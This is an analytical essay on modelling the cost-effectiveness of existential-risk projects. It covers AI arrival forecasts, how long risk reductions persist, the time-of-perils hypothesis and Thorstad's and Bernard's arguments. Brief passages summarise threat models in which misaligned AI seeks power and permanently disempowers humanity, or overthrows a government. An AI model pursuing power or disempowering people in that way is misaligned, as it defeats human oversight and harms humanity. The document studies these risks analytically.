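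This mistake is easy to make when several people supply the inputs. One person might estimate when AI will make projects obsolete, while another, estimating how much AI lowers the value of non-AI work, might well be thinking of the same obsolescence. A model can legitimately use both a multiplier and an obsolescence date if the multiplier covers something else, such as AI making a charity's staff more productive, but somebody has to write down what it covers.

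A modeller can also count an early arrival twice without using a multiplier. If AI ends the risk period and makes the project obsolete in the same year, including both effects does no harm, because the project's benefits stop in that year either way. But suppose a simulation draws the two dates separately, each with even odds of 5 and 30 years. Both dates are late in only a quarter of the runs, and in the rest the project stops after two effective years. The average is 6.5 effective years, instead of the 11 that a single shared date would give. Users of Rethink Priorities' 2023 tool can make this mistake if they enter uncertainty about the same arrival date in two places. Modellers can avoid it by drawing one arrival date in each run and deriving everything that depends on it from that date.

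A single multiplier for all projects will be wrong for some of them, even if it counts nothing twice. A project that works immediately and lasts two years has two effective years whether AI arrives in 5 years or in 30, so it needs no discount for obsolescence. A project that starts working after six years and then lasts twenty has no effective years if AI arrives in 5 years and all twenty if it arrives in 30, so its multiplier should be 0.5.

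### What forecasters expected in late 2026

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* collected forecasts in 2022 with median dates from 2040 to 2066, for slightly different kinds of advanced AI. If AI arrived in 2040, the biosecurity project would have 15 effective years with funding at the start of 2022. With funding at the start of 2027, it would be due to work from 2030 to the end of 2049, but would have only 10 effective years. Many forecasters now expect AI much sooner than 2040.

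METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did a lot to bring their dates forward. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, studied how far Anthropic, a leading AI company, uses AI to speed up its own research. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning.

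The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its dates within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human ones without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. On the same assumption, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government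 within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. A funder's timeline has to include the chance of a slowdown, so it would be somewhat longer.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main reason is how quickly AI has gone from failing at school competitions to solving famous open problems in mathematics. Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking deep questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because companies only care whether a new training method works, and the last fifteen years of progress have required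 little new theory.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) includes two estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI Futures forecaster, puts it at over 50%, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at around 20%. They differ mainly over whether AI can keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil thinks the evidence for a very large speed-up of this kind is too weak to give it a high probability. His median date for full automation is 2040.

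The longest timelines come from a panel that answered between April and May 2026, before METR's report. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defines this as affordable AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If it arrives, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, give a median of 2047.

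These dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, but experts had underestimated it too. In the panel's own survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open. This is a good reason to move the dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. A forecaster can be a few months behind on a benchmark and still be right that replacing professionals in every field takes decades.

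The table shows how many effective years the biosecurity project would have if each of these events ended the risk period.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Effective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | At most 13 (at 35%) or 7 (at 65%) |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel's debate | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Fewer than 10 |
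| Erdil, in Patel's debate | The same before 2029, then full automation | About 20% before 2029, 50% by 2040 | About 5 to 13 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Artificial general intelligence | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 | About 16 |

The upper limits for the AI Futures forecasters are generous because they rest on the assumption that if AI doesn't arrive by the stated year, it won't arrive before 2050 either. People who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 surely don't believe that. The ends of Erdil's range come from placing the remaining probability as early or as late as the two stated figures allow. The panel's figure combines its 80% with its conditional dates, on the assumption that the probability rises steadily between those dates.

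Much of the disagreement between forecasters makes no difference to this project. It has no effective years whether AI ends the danger in 2027 or 2029, and all twenty whether AI arrives in 2050, in 2065 or never. The expected number of effective years depends on how likely AI is to arrive before 2030 and how the remaining probability is spread across the 2030s and 2040s. If "the better part of a decade" means eight years, Patel's change of mind takes the project from five effective years to none. A funder who gives equal weight to the expert panel (16 effective years) and to an arrival before 2030 (zero) should use about 8.

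But this calculation depends on when the danger from pandemics will end, which none of these forecasters was estimating. A company could replace all its researchers with AI in 2027 without making a pandemic any less likely that year, because better defences would still have to be manufactured and distributed. If AI arrived at the start of 2028 and took another five years to reduce pandemic risk, the project would have three effective years instead of none.

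## Persistence: how long a reduction in risk lasts

Persistence is the number of years for which a project keeps risk below what it would otherwise have been. Many projects stop reducing risk long before AI arrives or the danger ends, for example because a government repeals a law, a stockpile expires, or a research method goes out of use. In Muñoz Morán's 2023 model, persistence can range from one year to forever.

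### Persistence, lag and the size of the cut

Three numbers describe a project in this kind of model: its lag, its persistence P, and the fraction f of each year's risk that it removes. If the risk in year t would have been rₜ, the project reduces it to (1 − f)rₜ in the P years after the lag and does not change the risk in any other year.

Muñoz Morán illustrates this with deliberately extreme annual risks of 50%, 50%, 20%, 40%, 10% and 20%. A project that halves risk for three years changes the first three to 25%, 25% and 10%, which raises humanity's chance of surviving all six years from 8.6% to 21.9%. If the same project had a lag of one year, it would halve the risks in years two to four, and the chance of survival would be 19.4%. The chance is lower, even though the project's size and persistence are the same, because the project halves the 40% risk in year four instead of the 50% risk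 in year one.

The value of a reduction in risk is roughly its size multiplied by how long it lasts. If risk is low and steady, halving it for one year is worth about as much as cutting it by 5% for ten years. An expert who tells a funder that a grant "cuts pandemic risk by 5%" has therefore left out how long the reduction lasts. If the expert means one year and the modeller enters ten, the result is ten times too high.

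Lag can also shorten persistence, depending on why the effect ends. Masks that last ten years from delivery give ten years of protection even if they arrive late, but a policy that the next government will abolish loses a year of protection for every year it takes to start.

Some real policies have lasted less than the five years of Muñoz Morán's hypothetical law on computing power. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The order included provisions for developers to share safety information about their models with the government, according to the Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. A provision that needed a year to take effect would have been in effect for less than three months.

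This is only one case, and an executive order is easier to undo than a law, because a president can revoke it without a vote in Congress. Some of the order's effects may also have outlasted it, since officials still had what they had learned from developers. But the incoming administration had signalled the repeal during the transition, so a modeller in late 2024 would have had good reason to assume very short persistence.

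### When somebody else would have acted

A project's effect can last ten years but make a difference for less time than that. In Muñoz Morán's example, a donor takes an action that protects the world for ten years, but somebody else would otherwise have taken the same action in year 5, so the world would have been protected in years 5 to 14 anyway. The table shows how the donor's contribution depends on what the other person does instead, assuming that two overlapping actions protect no better than one.

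| If the donor acts, the other person | Protected years | Extra years of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Acts in year 5 anyway | 1 to 14 | 4 |
| Never acts | 1 to 10 | 0 |
| Waits until the donor's effect ends | 1 to 20 | 10 |

If the other person never acts, the donor adds years 1 to 4 but the world loses years 11 to 14. If risk is steady, the net benefit is close to zero, despite a decade of visible results. If the other person waits, the donor adds ten years.

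The disagreement disappears if the danger ends after year 10. The donor then adds four years of protection in all three cases, because protection after year 10 has no value. So a funder who has short AI timelines and thinks AI will end the danger needs to know when somebody else would have acted, but can worry less about what that person does later.

The definition of persistence already includes a comparison with what would have happened without the intervention, but modellers don't always make that comparison. They may enter the shelf life of a stockpile or the expected lifetime of a law, forgetting that another government might have bought the stockpile or passed the law a few years later.

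### Where the 28.6 years come from

In Muñoz Morán's worked case, the annual risk of extinction is 0.2229% for a century, then 0.01% for 9,900 years. With these risks, halving risk for five years gains 28.6 years. Muñoz Morán describes the higher figure as approximating "a one in five chance of surviving" the century. That should be a one-in-five chance of extinction, because a 0.997771 chance of surviving each year gives about a 0.8 chance of surviving all hundred.

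Without the project, the first century contributes 89.5 of the 5,116.5 expected years. The later period contributes the other 5,027, which is the 80% chance that humanity reaches it multiplied by the 6,284 years expected if it does.

The project raises the chance of surviving the first five years from 98.89% to 99.44%, and a world that survives them lasts about 5,169 more years on average. The years when the project is working account for less than 0.02 of the 28.6 years gained.

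A project that halved risk for ten years instead of five would gain 57.4 years, almost exactly twice as much. The gain grows in proportion to persistence only while the danger lasts.

### Why the value flattens

Muñoz Morán also reports results for the more realistic cut of one ten-thousandth of the existing risk. The table gives the gain in present-day years of the world for a time of perils, constant risk, and two dangerous eras separated by a safer one. All the figures apply when every year has the same value, and they are far higher if value grows.

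| Persistence | Time of perils | Constant risk | Two dangerous eras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00177 | 0.0000999 | 0.00146 |
| 5 years | 0.00887 | 0.000498 | 0.00728 |
| 50 years | 0.0884 | 0.00474 | 0.0725 |
| 500 years | 0.207 | 0.0302 | 0.170 |
| 2,000 years | 0.312 | 0.0443 | 0.382 |

In the time of perils, a reduction in risk that lasts 50 years is worth 50 times as much as one that lasts a year. Extending it from 50 years to 2,000 multiplies its value by only 3.5.

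To see why, take one year of protection at a time. Its value is:

f × (risk in that year) × (chance of reaching that year) × (value of survival)

The worked case's risks, combined with the table's longer horizon of 120,000 years, reproduce the time-of-perils column to within about 2%. Humanity is certain to reach year 1, and surviving it is worth about 8,100 years, so that year's protection is worth 0.0018 years. The chance of reaching year 100 is only 80%, but if humanity survives that year, the dangerous era is over and it can expect another 10,000 years, so the protection is still worth 0.0018 years. In year 101, the project still removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, but because annual risk has dropped from 0.2229% to 0.01%, the protection is worth only 0.00008 years, about 1/22 of its value the year before.

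Muñoz Morán explains the diminishing returns differently, arguing that humanity is less likely to be around in later years to benefit. That explains the column for constant risk, but the effect is slow, and an extra year of protection after a century is still worth about 80% as much as one at the start. The report's general lesson, that an extra year is "much more valuable" for a one-year project than for a hundred-year project, fits the time of perils better.

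The sooner the danger ends, the sooner extra persistence stops adding much value. If the dangerous era lasts ten years instead of a hundred, with the same annual risks, a project whose effect lasts five years is worth 0.0109 years and one whose effect lasts fifty years is worth 0.0258, only 2.4 times as much for ten times the persistence. A funder who expects AI to end the danger within a decade should therefore pay little extra for a project whose effect lasts fifty years, and much more for one that starts quickly.

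In the column with two dangerous eras, extending persistence from 500 to 2,000 years more than doubles the project's value, presumably because its effect then lasts into the second era. The 2,000-year project is worth more in this column than in the time of perils, even though the world is more dangerous overall.

The asteroid shield, Muñoz Morán's example of a project that could last for thousands of years, doesn't fit the table well. In the table, each project removes a fixed fraction of total risk, so the amount it removes shrinks as the total falls. But asteroids don't become rarer when humanity deals with AI and engineered pandemics. Consider a hypothetical shield that removes all asteroid risk, which makes up one ten-thousandth of total risk today. In its first year, it's worth the same 0.0018 years as any other project in the table. If asteroid risk would stay constant without the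 shield, the shield adds nearly that much every year. After 2,000 years it has added about 3.3 years, ten times the table's figure.

But a safer civilisation would probably build its own shield. If it did so in year 101, the original shield would add nothing after that, and its value would be about 0.18 years. Long persistence is valuable here only if the danger remains and nobody else removes it.

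### The conjecture that few effects last fifty years

Muñoz Morán suggests that persistence is unlikely to exceed fifty years, and calls this an empirical hypothesis. Politics and technology change, which weakens the effect of earlier work. Given enough time, somebody else is also likely to do something similar. Some actions might reduce risk a lot for a short time, or a little for a long time, but actions that reduce it a lot for a long time are rare.

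The argument from changing politics and technology is plausible for most of the projects funders now compare. It's hard to name a safety technique for today's AI models that will matter in 2076, and a nuclear weapons treaty works only while governments observe it. But the report has no data on how long past projects lasted, and says persistence probably deserves its own theoretical and empirical study.

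If large, lasting reductions in risk are rare, modellers should usually assume that longer-lasting effects are smaller. That doesn't justify limiting persistence to fifty years, because a small reduction could last longer. A simulation that draws size and persistence independently, as Rethink Priorities' 2023 tool does, will produce some runs in which a large reduction lasts for decades. If such reductions are as rare as Muñoz Morán thinks, the average across runs will be too high.

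In a time of perils, the exact limit matters less than how long a project lasts. Raising the limit from 50 to 2,000 years makes the best case 3.5 times better, but a 50-year project is worth fifty times as much as a one-year project. It would therefore be more useful to find out whether typical grants last two years or twenty. With constant risk, the limit matters more, because a 2,000-year project is worth more than nine times as much as a 50-year one.

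### Could AI work have permanent effects?

The limit matters most for AI safety because, as calebp argued against the 2023 tool, a project might help to build an aligned superintelligence, which could then keep risk very low for as long as it exists. Shiller worked around this by setting later risk very low and treating the project as a small boost to building that superintelligence.

This works if the only possible outcomes are aligned superintelligence and extinction. Suppose aligned superintelligence would bring annual risk down to 0.01%, giving humanity about 10,000 expected years, and a project makes this outcome more likely by one in 10,000. The project is then worth one year of the world. A user gets the same answer by entering a one-in-10,000 reduction in the chance of extinction around the date when the outcome is decided. The project's persistence can be short, because the background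 settings already include the low risk afterwards.

The workaround works less well if humanity might survive without aligned superintelligence and still face an annual risk of 0.2229%. That world has about 450 expected years. If the horizon is very distant, counting it as extinction overstates the AI project's benefit by only 5%. But with a horizon of 1,000 years, like the tool's default, the safe world has about 952 expected years and the risky one about 400. The project has a one in 10,000 chance of gaining the difference, 552 years. The workaround uses all 952 years as the gain, which is 72% too much.

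The workaround also distorts the value of the other causes. If there is a 50% chance of getting aligned superintelligence, preventing a pandemic today saves a future that could be either of these worlds, worth about 5,200 years on average over the very long horizon. Setting later risk very low in every run raises that value to 10,000 years, so biosecurity and nuclear projects look almost twice as good as they should, while the AI project looks only 5% too good. Over 1,000 years, the other projects look 41% too good and the AI project 72%. The workaround therefore favours biosecurity and nuclear projects over the very long horizon, but the AI project over 1,000 years.

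A user could run the tool once for each world and average the results for biosecurity. That wouldn't work for the AI project, because its main effect is to change which of the two worlds comes about, and the tool has no input for this. Shiller conceded in the comments on Rethink Priorities' post that such changes of trajectory "seem potentially hugely significant" but are hard to model with any confidence. So the reply answers calebp's objection only for someone who expects either alignment or extinction.

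People disagree about whether anything can be permanent. In the same comments, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a global dictatorship would have about a 5% chance of lasting more than ten billion years, citing modern technology and particularly AI. Vasco Grilo guessed about one in a million. Grilo was sceptical partly because, in projects whose effects people can measure accurately, such as those in global health, the benefit over what would have happened anyway fades within years or decades. Greenblatt doubted that people could learn much about this from historical cases.

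Greenblatt seems right that malaria programmes are weak evidence about a superintelligence that could enforce a policy indefinitely. But Greenblatt's guess of 5% has no track record behind it either, and the two guesses differ by a factor of 50,000. Averaging them would give about 2.5%, which is half of Greenblatt's number. If a model includes permanent effects, its result therefore depends largely on whoever thinks they are most likely.

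Even if a system is permanent, the project that builds it might not have a permanent effect, because somebody else might have built the system a little later. Suppose a project has a one-in-10,000 chance of bringing aligned superintelligence forward by three years, and so of sparing the world three years of high risk. On the figures above, this is worth about 0.006 years, compared with roughly one year if the project decides whether aligned superintelligence ever arrives. The second figure is about 150 times the first, and which one applies depends entirely on what other researchers would have done. People who think there will be only one chance to align a superintelligence will use the larger figure.

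Permanent effects are compatible with part of Muñoz Morán's conjecture. A single grant is unlikely to greatly change humanity's chance of getting aligned superintelligence, so it would count as an action that reduces risk a little for a long time. But calebp's objection does undermine using a fifty-year limit for AI projects, where a tiny change in the odds could be worth more than a large cut in risk that lasts for a decade.

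### Money that is no longer there

A commenter on Rethink Priorities' post pointed out that money spent on lowering risk in 2025 isn't available in 2026, so risk in 2026 may be higher than it would otherwise have been. The 2023 tool doesn't account for this.

If a funder would otherwise have spent the same $10 million a year later on an equally good project whose effects last just as long, spending it now only moves the protection forward by a year. When risk is steady, this adds a year of protection at the start and removes one at the end, much as in the earlier example of a donor whose action stops somebody else from acting.

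This is a reason to think about when to spend, but it shouldn't change the ranking of projects that compete for the same money this year. Each uses the same $10 million, and the model already divides by the cost. Subtracting the value of the lost future project as well would count the same dollars twice if the funder then compared the result with other uses of the money.

Money spent later can also be less useful than money spent earlier. A grant that trains researchers can make next year's grants more effective, so spending now can lower later risk too. And if the danger ends or reaches a crisis within a few years, some of the money a funder saves will arrive too late to help. A project that takes three years to have an effect may no longer have enough time if the funder waits two years to start it.

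## The end of the risk period and the value of survival

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan and describes a dangerous present followed by a safe future. Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets inventing technologies powerful enough to destroy them, with only the lucky or prudent ones surviving. Modelling this hypothesis requires four inputs: how long the dangerous period lasts, how high the risk is during it, how much risk remains afterwards, and how fast the value of a year grows.

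In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad writes the hypothesis as a formula, using centuries as the unit. The dangerous period lasts N centuries, each with risk r, and the residual risk is s per century. If every century has the same value v, the expected value of the future is:

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … + (1 − r)ᴺ] + (1 − r)ᴺ × v(1 − s)/s

The expected value of the future is the value of the dangerous centuries plus the chance of surviving all of them multiplied by the value of the safe future that follows. If this century has a 20% risk and every later one has 0.1%, the future is worth 800 centuries like the present one, compared with four if the risk stays at 20%.

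### Why high risk can make it less valuable to reduce risk

Thorstad challenges two beliefs that are often held together: that the risk this century is very high, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. The argument starts from Ord's simple model, in which risk is the same every century and the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Even if that risk is 20%, removing a tenth of it this century is worth only a tenth of the value of one century, and removing all of it is worth only one century's value, because some other catastrophe will probably come soon.

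This may change if future centuries are worth more than this one, because more people will be alive or their lives will be better. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in present-day centuries, if the value of each century grows and risk stays constant. The tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first under linear growth, a hundred times as much under quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much under cubic growth.

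| Growth of value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth helps far more when risk is low, because humanity has to survive long enough to enjoy it. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth is realistic. It would require people to keep settling space in every direction for many centuries, while demographers' best models project a shrinking population.

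Projects with longer-lasting effects don't have astronomical value either. Cutting the risk by 10% in every century forever would be worth five-ninths of a century. A permanent cut of 90% would be worth 45 centuries, but nobody has proposed a project that could achieve it.

The remaining possibility is that risk will fall by itself. Thorstad concludes that anyone who thinks both that present risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable needs the time of perils hypothesis to be true.

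### How short and how safe

In a time of perils, a project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk is worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is at most f centuries, so nearly all the value has to come from the second part. The second part is the extinction risk that the project removes, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table gives the results, again in present-day centuries, for a project that removes a tenth of a 20% risk.

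| Residual risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries for a two-century period with a residual risk of 0.1%, but its table and formula both give 16.)

So the period has to be short and the residual risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same danger every day for a year. The first has a 64% chance of living to Monday and should spend heavily on safety. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

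If the dangerous period is short enough, the paper's headline conclusion reverses, and higher present risk makes the project more valuable. For example, if the danger lasts two centuries and the residual risk is 0.1%, the project is worth 16 centuries when present risk is 20%, but only 9 when it is 10%. There is more risk to remove, and the safe future is close enough that humanity will probably reach it. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the project is worth about 30% less at 20% risk than at 10%. The turning point is roughly 1/r centuries of danger, where r is the present risk, or five centuries when the risk is 20%. Somebody who expects AI to end the danger within decades is well below that point, and can consistently believe that risk is high and that this makes the work more important.

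For such a person, residual risk matters much more than the exact length of the period. Muñoz Morán's annual risks are 0.2229% during the period and 0.01% afterwards. With these risks and no time horizon, shortening the period from a hundred years to ten raises the value of survival from about 8,100 years to about 9,800. Lowering the residual risk to 0.001% a year instead raises it to about 80,000. A residual risk of 0.01% a year is not especially low by Thorstad's standards, because it is about 1% a century, the top row of the table.

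### What background risk does to a biosecurity estimate

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies the same reasoning to an estimate that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published in 2017. They calculated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1%. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and estimated the biological risk using three methods.

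Thorstad corrects two problems in the original calculation. It leaves out every other way humanity could die out in those million years, and it assumes that today's spending lowers biological risk in all 10,000 centuries. The table shows the cost of saving one year of life before the corrections, and after them for two levels of total risk.

| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | Total risk of 20% a century | Total risk of 1% a century |
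|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $1,000 | $13 to $50 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The $13 figure combines a biological risk of 2% with a total risk of 1%, which is impossible. Thorstad's benchmark is about $100 per year of life, based on GiveWell's estimates for the best global health charities. After the corrections, biosecurity beats this benchmark only with the highest estimate of biological risk and a low total risk.

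The paper largely sets aside the time of perils, but it is easy to add. At the top of the last row, where biological risk is 0.014%, a year of life costs about $36,000 if total risk stays constant at 20%. If total risk drops to 1% after this century, a year of life costs about $1,800. If total risk drops to 0.01%, the cost is about $28, which is within the range of the original estimate. The project and the present risk are the same in all three cases, so whether biosecurity is more cost-effective than malaria nets depends on the assumed risk in later centuries.

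Thorstad makes a similar objection to Nick Bostrom's calculation that, if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad points out that this refers to the total risk over a billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million in every century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many people estimate for this century.

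The complaint is much weaker in a time of perils. If the risk is 10% in this century and each of the next two, then drops to zero, lowering it by 0.01 percentage points this century lowers the total risk by 0.0081 percentage points. A small reduction now therefore lowers the total risk by nearly the same amount, as Bostrom's calculation requires.

### The 2023 results for different kinds of growth

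Risk and growth interact even more strongly in Muñoz Morán's results. The table gives the gain, in present-day years of the world, from removing one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years.

| Growth of value | Constant risk | Time of perils | Ratio of the two | Two dangerous periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000498 | 0.00887 | 18 | 0.00728 |
| Linear | 0.00274 | 0.911 | 330 | 0.737 |
| Quadratic | 0.0250 | 182 | 7,300 | 147 |
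| Cubic | 0.337 | 54,600 | 160,000 | 44,100 |
| Fast, then capped | 180 | 8,620 | 48 | 6,990 |

Moving from constant risk to a time of perils makes the project 18 times as valuable with no growth and about 160,000 times as valuable with cubic growth. Under cubic growth, a year 10,000 years from now is about a million times as valuable as a year today. Humanity has a 30% chance of surviving that long in the time-of-perils scenario, but only about one chance in five billion if the risk stays at 0.2229% a year.

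The last row is the most relevant to AI because it uses the growth curve that Muñoz Morán links to transformative AI. The project is worth 180 years even under constant risk, because humanity will probably survive long enough to benefit from growth that comes so soon. A funder who expects AI to make the world vastly richer within decades can therefore value survival highly without believing in a time of perils.

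A second dangerous period lowers the project's value by only 18–19%, which makes sense if that period resembles the first, since humanity would then have an 80% chance of surviving it. The report's summary, however, gives a reduction of about 25%. The summary and the table also differ on how much more valuable the project is with cubic growth than with no growth in a time of perils. The ratio is 11 million in the summary and about 6.2 million in the table.

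Later dangers can still matter a lot. If a century as dangerous as this one came round every six centuries forever, the expected future would shrink from about 8,100 years to about 2,000. Not every decline in risk has the same effect as a time of perils. In the report's case of gradually decaying risk, the default settings make the project only 5% more valuable than constant risk does when value doesn't grow.

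### Wisdom, wealth and space

People who think risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad observes that future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs a separate reason. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examined three such reasons and concluded that the hypothesis that risk will fall was "probably false". The later version, *High risk, low reward*, more cautiously finds the arguments inconclusive.

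Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail and tries to estimate how much particular improvements could achieve. If a country with a twentieth of the world's people began to care about everyone in the world, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, and so perhaps twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. Thorstad thinks that falls far short of what the hypothesis requires. Governments could also become more patient, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

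The second argument, which Thorstad considers among the best, comes from a growth model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020. Risk in the model rises with consumption, C, and falls with the output of a safety sector, H:

risk = constant × Cᵉ / Hᵇ

The exponents e and b determine how strongly each one affects risk. As people become richer, they gain less from consuming more and lose more by dying, so it makes sense to move workers and researchers into safety. If safety output lowers risk fast enough, risk eventually falls exponentially towards zero.

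Thorstad objects that the most feared dangers, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology rather than consumption. New safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also direct them towards it. The result also requires society to divide its resources optimally, although each country would prefer to let others pay for safety. Finally, risk in the model may rise for several centuries before it falls, which makes it harder to use the model to argue for a short risk period.

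Space settlement would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against an AI that had taken control of Earth, and suspects that people able to infect everyone on Earth could also get the pathogen to Mars. Settlements many light years away would be safer, but they won't exist for millennia.

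These objections to the idea that risk will fall within a century or two seem strong. However, Thorstad leaves out AI, the reason most believers in a short risk period give, and explains in a footnote that a proper answer would not fit in the paper. In an online discussion, Thorstad accepted that many people rely on the AI argument and suggested that the weakness of the other arguments makes it more important to get this one right.

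### What AI would have to do to end the danger

David Bernard took up that argument in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities. He examines a strong version of the hypothesis, in which AI is the main source of danger now, aligned AI then reduces all risks to almost nothing, and the resulting future is so valuable that reducing existential risk matters more than anything else. Bernard lists four groups of premises, 18 in total, that this version might require.

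The first group has six premises about the present danger. Five come from Joe Carlsmith's analysis of how AI systems might seek power: companies can build AI that plans strategically, they have strong incentives to use it, misaligned systems are much easier to build than aligned ones, some misaligned systems seek power, and some of those permanently disempower humanity. The sixth is that nothing else kills everyone before aligned AI exists.

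The second group must hold for the risk period to end. Aligned AI must be capable enough to deal with the other existential risks and must prevent anyone from building misaligned AI later. It must stay aligned indefinitely and out of the hands of people who would misuse it. There must also be no fatal danger that nobody has thought of yet.

Bernard's discussion of pandemics shows how demanding this is. AI would end the danger if technology favoured defence over attack, but nobody knows in advance whether it will. Otherwise AI would have to stop people from using biological weapons, which might require more surveillance than the public would accept. Wars between great powers could be harder to prevent than natural disasters, and AI might make them more likely by speeding up arms races.

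The remaining premises concern value. Five are predictions that AI will help to create a large future, that human lives in it will be good, that animals and digital minds won't suffer too much, and that humanity won't meet aliens. The last two are the moral premises that value adds up across lives and that future lives count for nearly as much as present ones.

If all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the whole case has a probability of 0.00038%. The probability rises to 0.56% if each premise has a 75% chance, and to 15% if each has a 90% chance. Doubling the probability of any one premise doubles the result. In a reply to a reader, Bernard was least sure of the second group of premises, especially that AI could be powerful enough to nearly eliminate the other risks and could stay aligned almost forever. The absence of unknown dangers seemed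 to him the least plausible premise of all.

Bernard warns that these numbers "should mean little", and there are good reasons to think they are too low. The premises are correlated, since an AI that can prevent engineered pandemics can probably also stop people from building misaligned AI. If each of the five premises in the second group had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only 3% if they were independent, but 50% if they were all true or all false together. Some premises also aren't necessary. Bernard agreed with a commenter that the case would still work if AI were the only serious danger.

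The calculation also treats the future as worthless if any one premise fails, though many failures would only reduce its value. A future without digital minds could still contain billions of people for a very long time. A cost-effectiveness model mainly needs the second group and some assumption about how good an average year will be, which is much less than the full case.

Bernard quotes a far more optimistic researcher, Carl Shulman, who thinks the yearly risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Cheap detectors and sterilisation would protect people from pathogens, small local supply chains would recover quickly from disasters, and AI could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman also argues that a better than even chance of reaching such a state is enough, because the expected future would then be at least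 half as long as if success were guaranteed, and a factor of two hardly matters when the numbers are this large.

### The dispute over astronomical value

The same disagreement appeared in comments on the announcement of Rethink Priorities' 2023 tool. The tool's default horizon of 1,000 years allows for about 10¹¹ more lives. Zach Stein-Perlman suggested that surviving the time of perils would be worth the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy human lives. Most of these lives would not be biologically human, and they would depend on technology close to the limits of physics, such as self-copying probes that travel at nearly the speed of light. Stein-Perlman feared that the tool would undervalue work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

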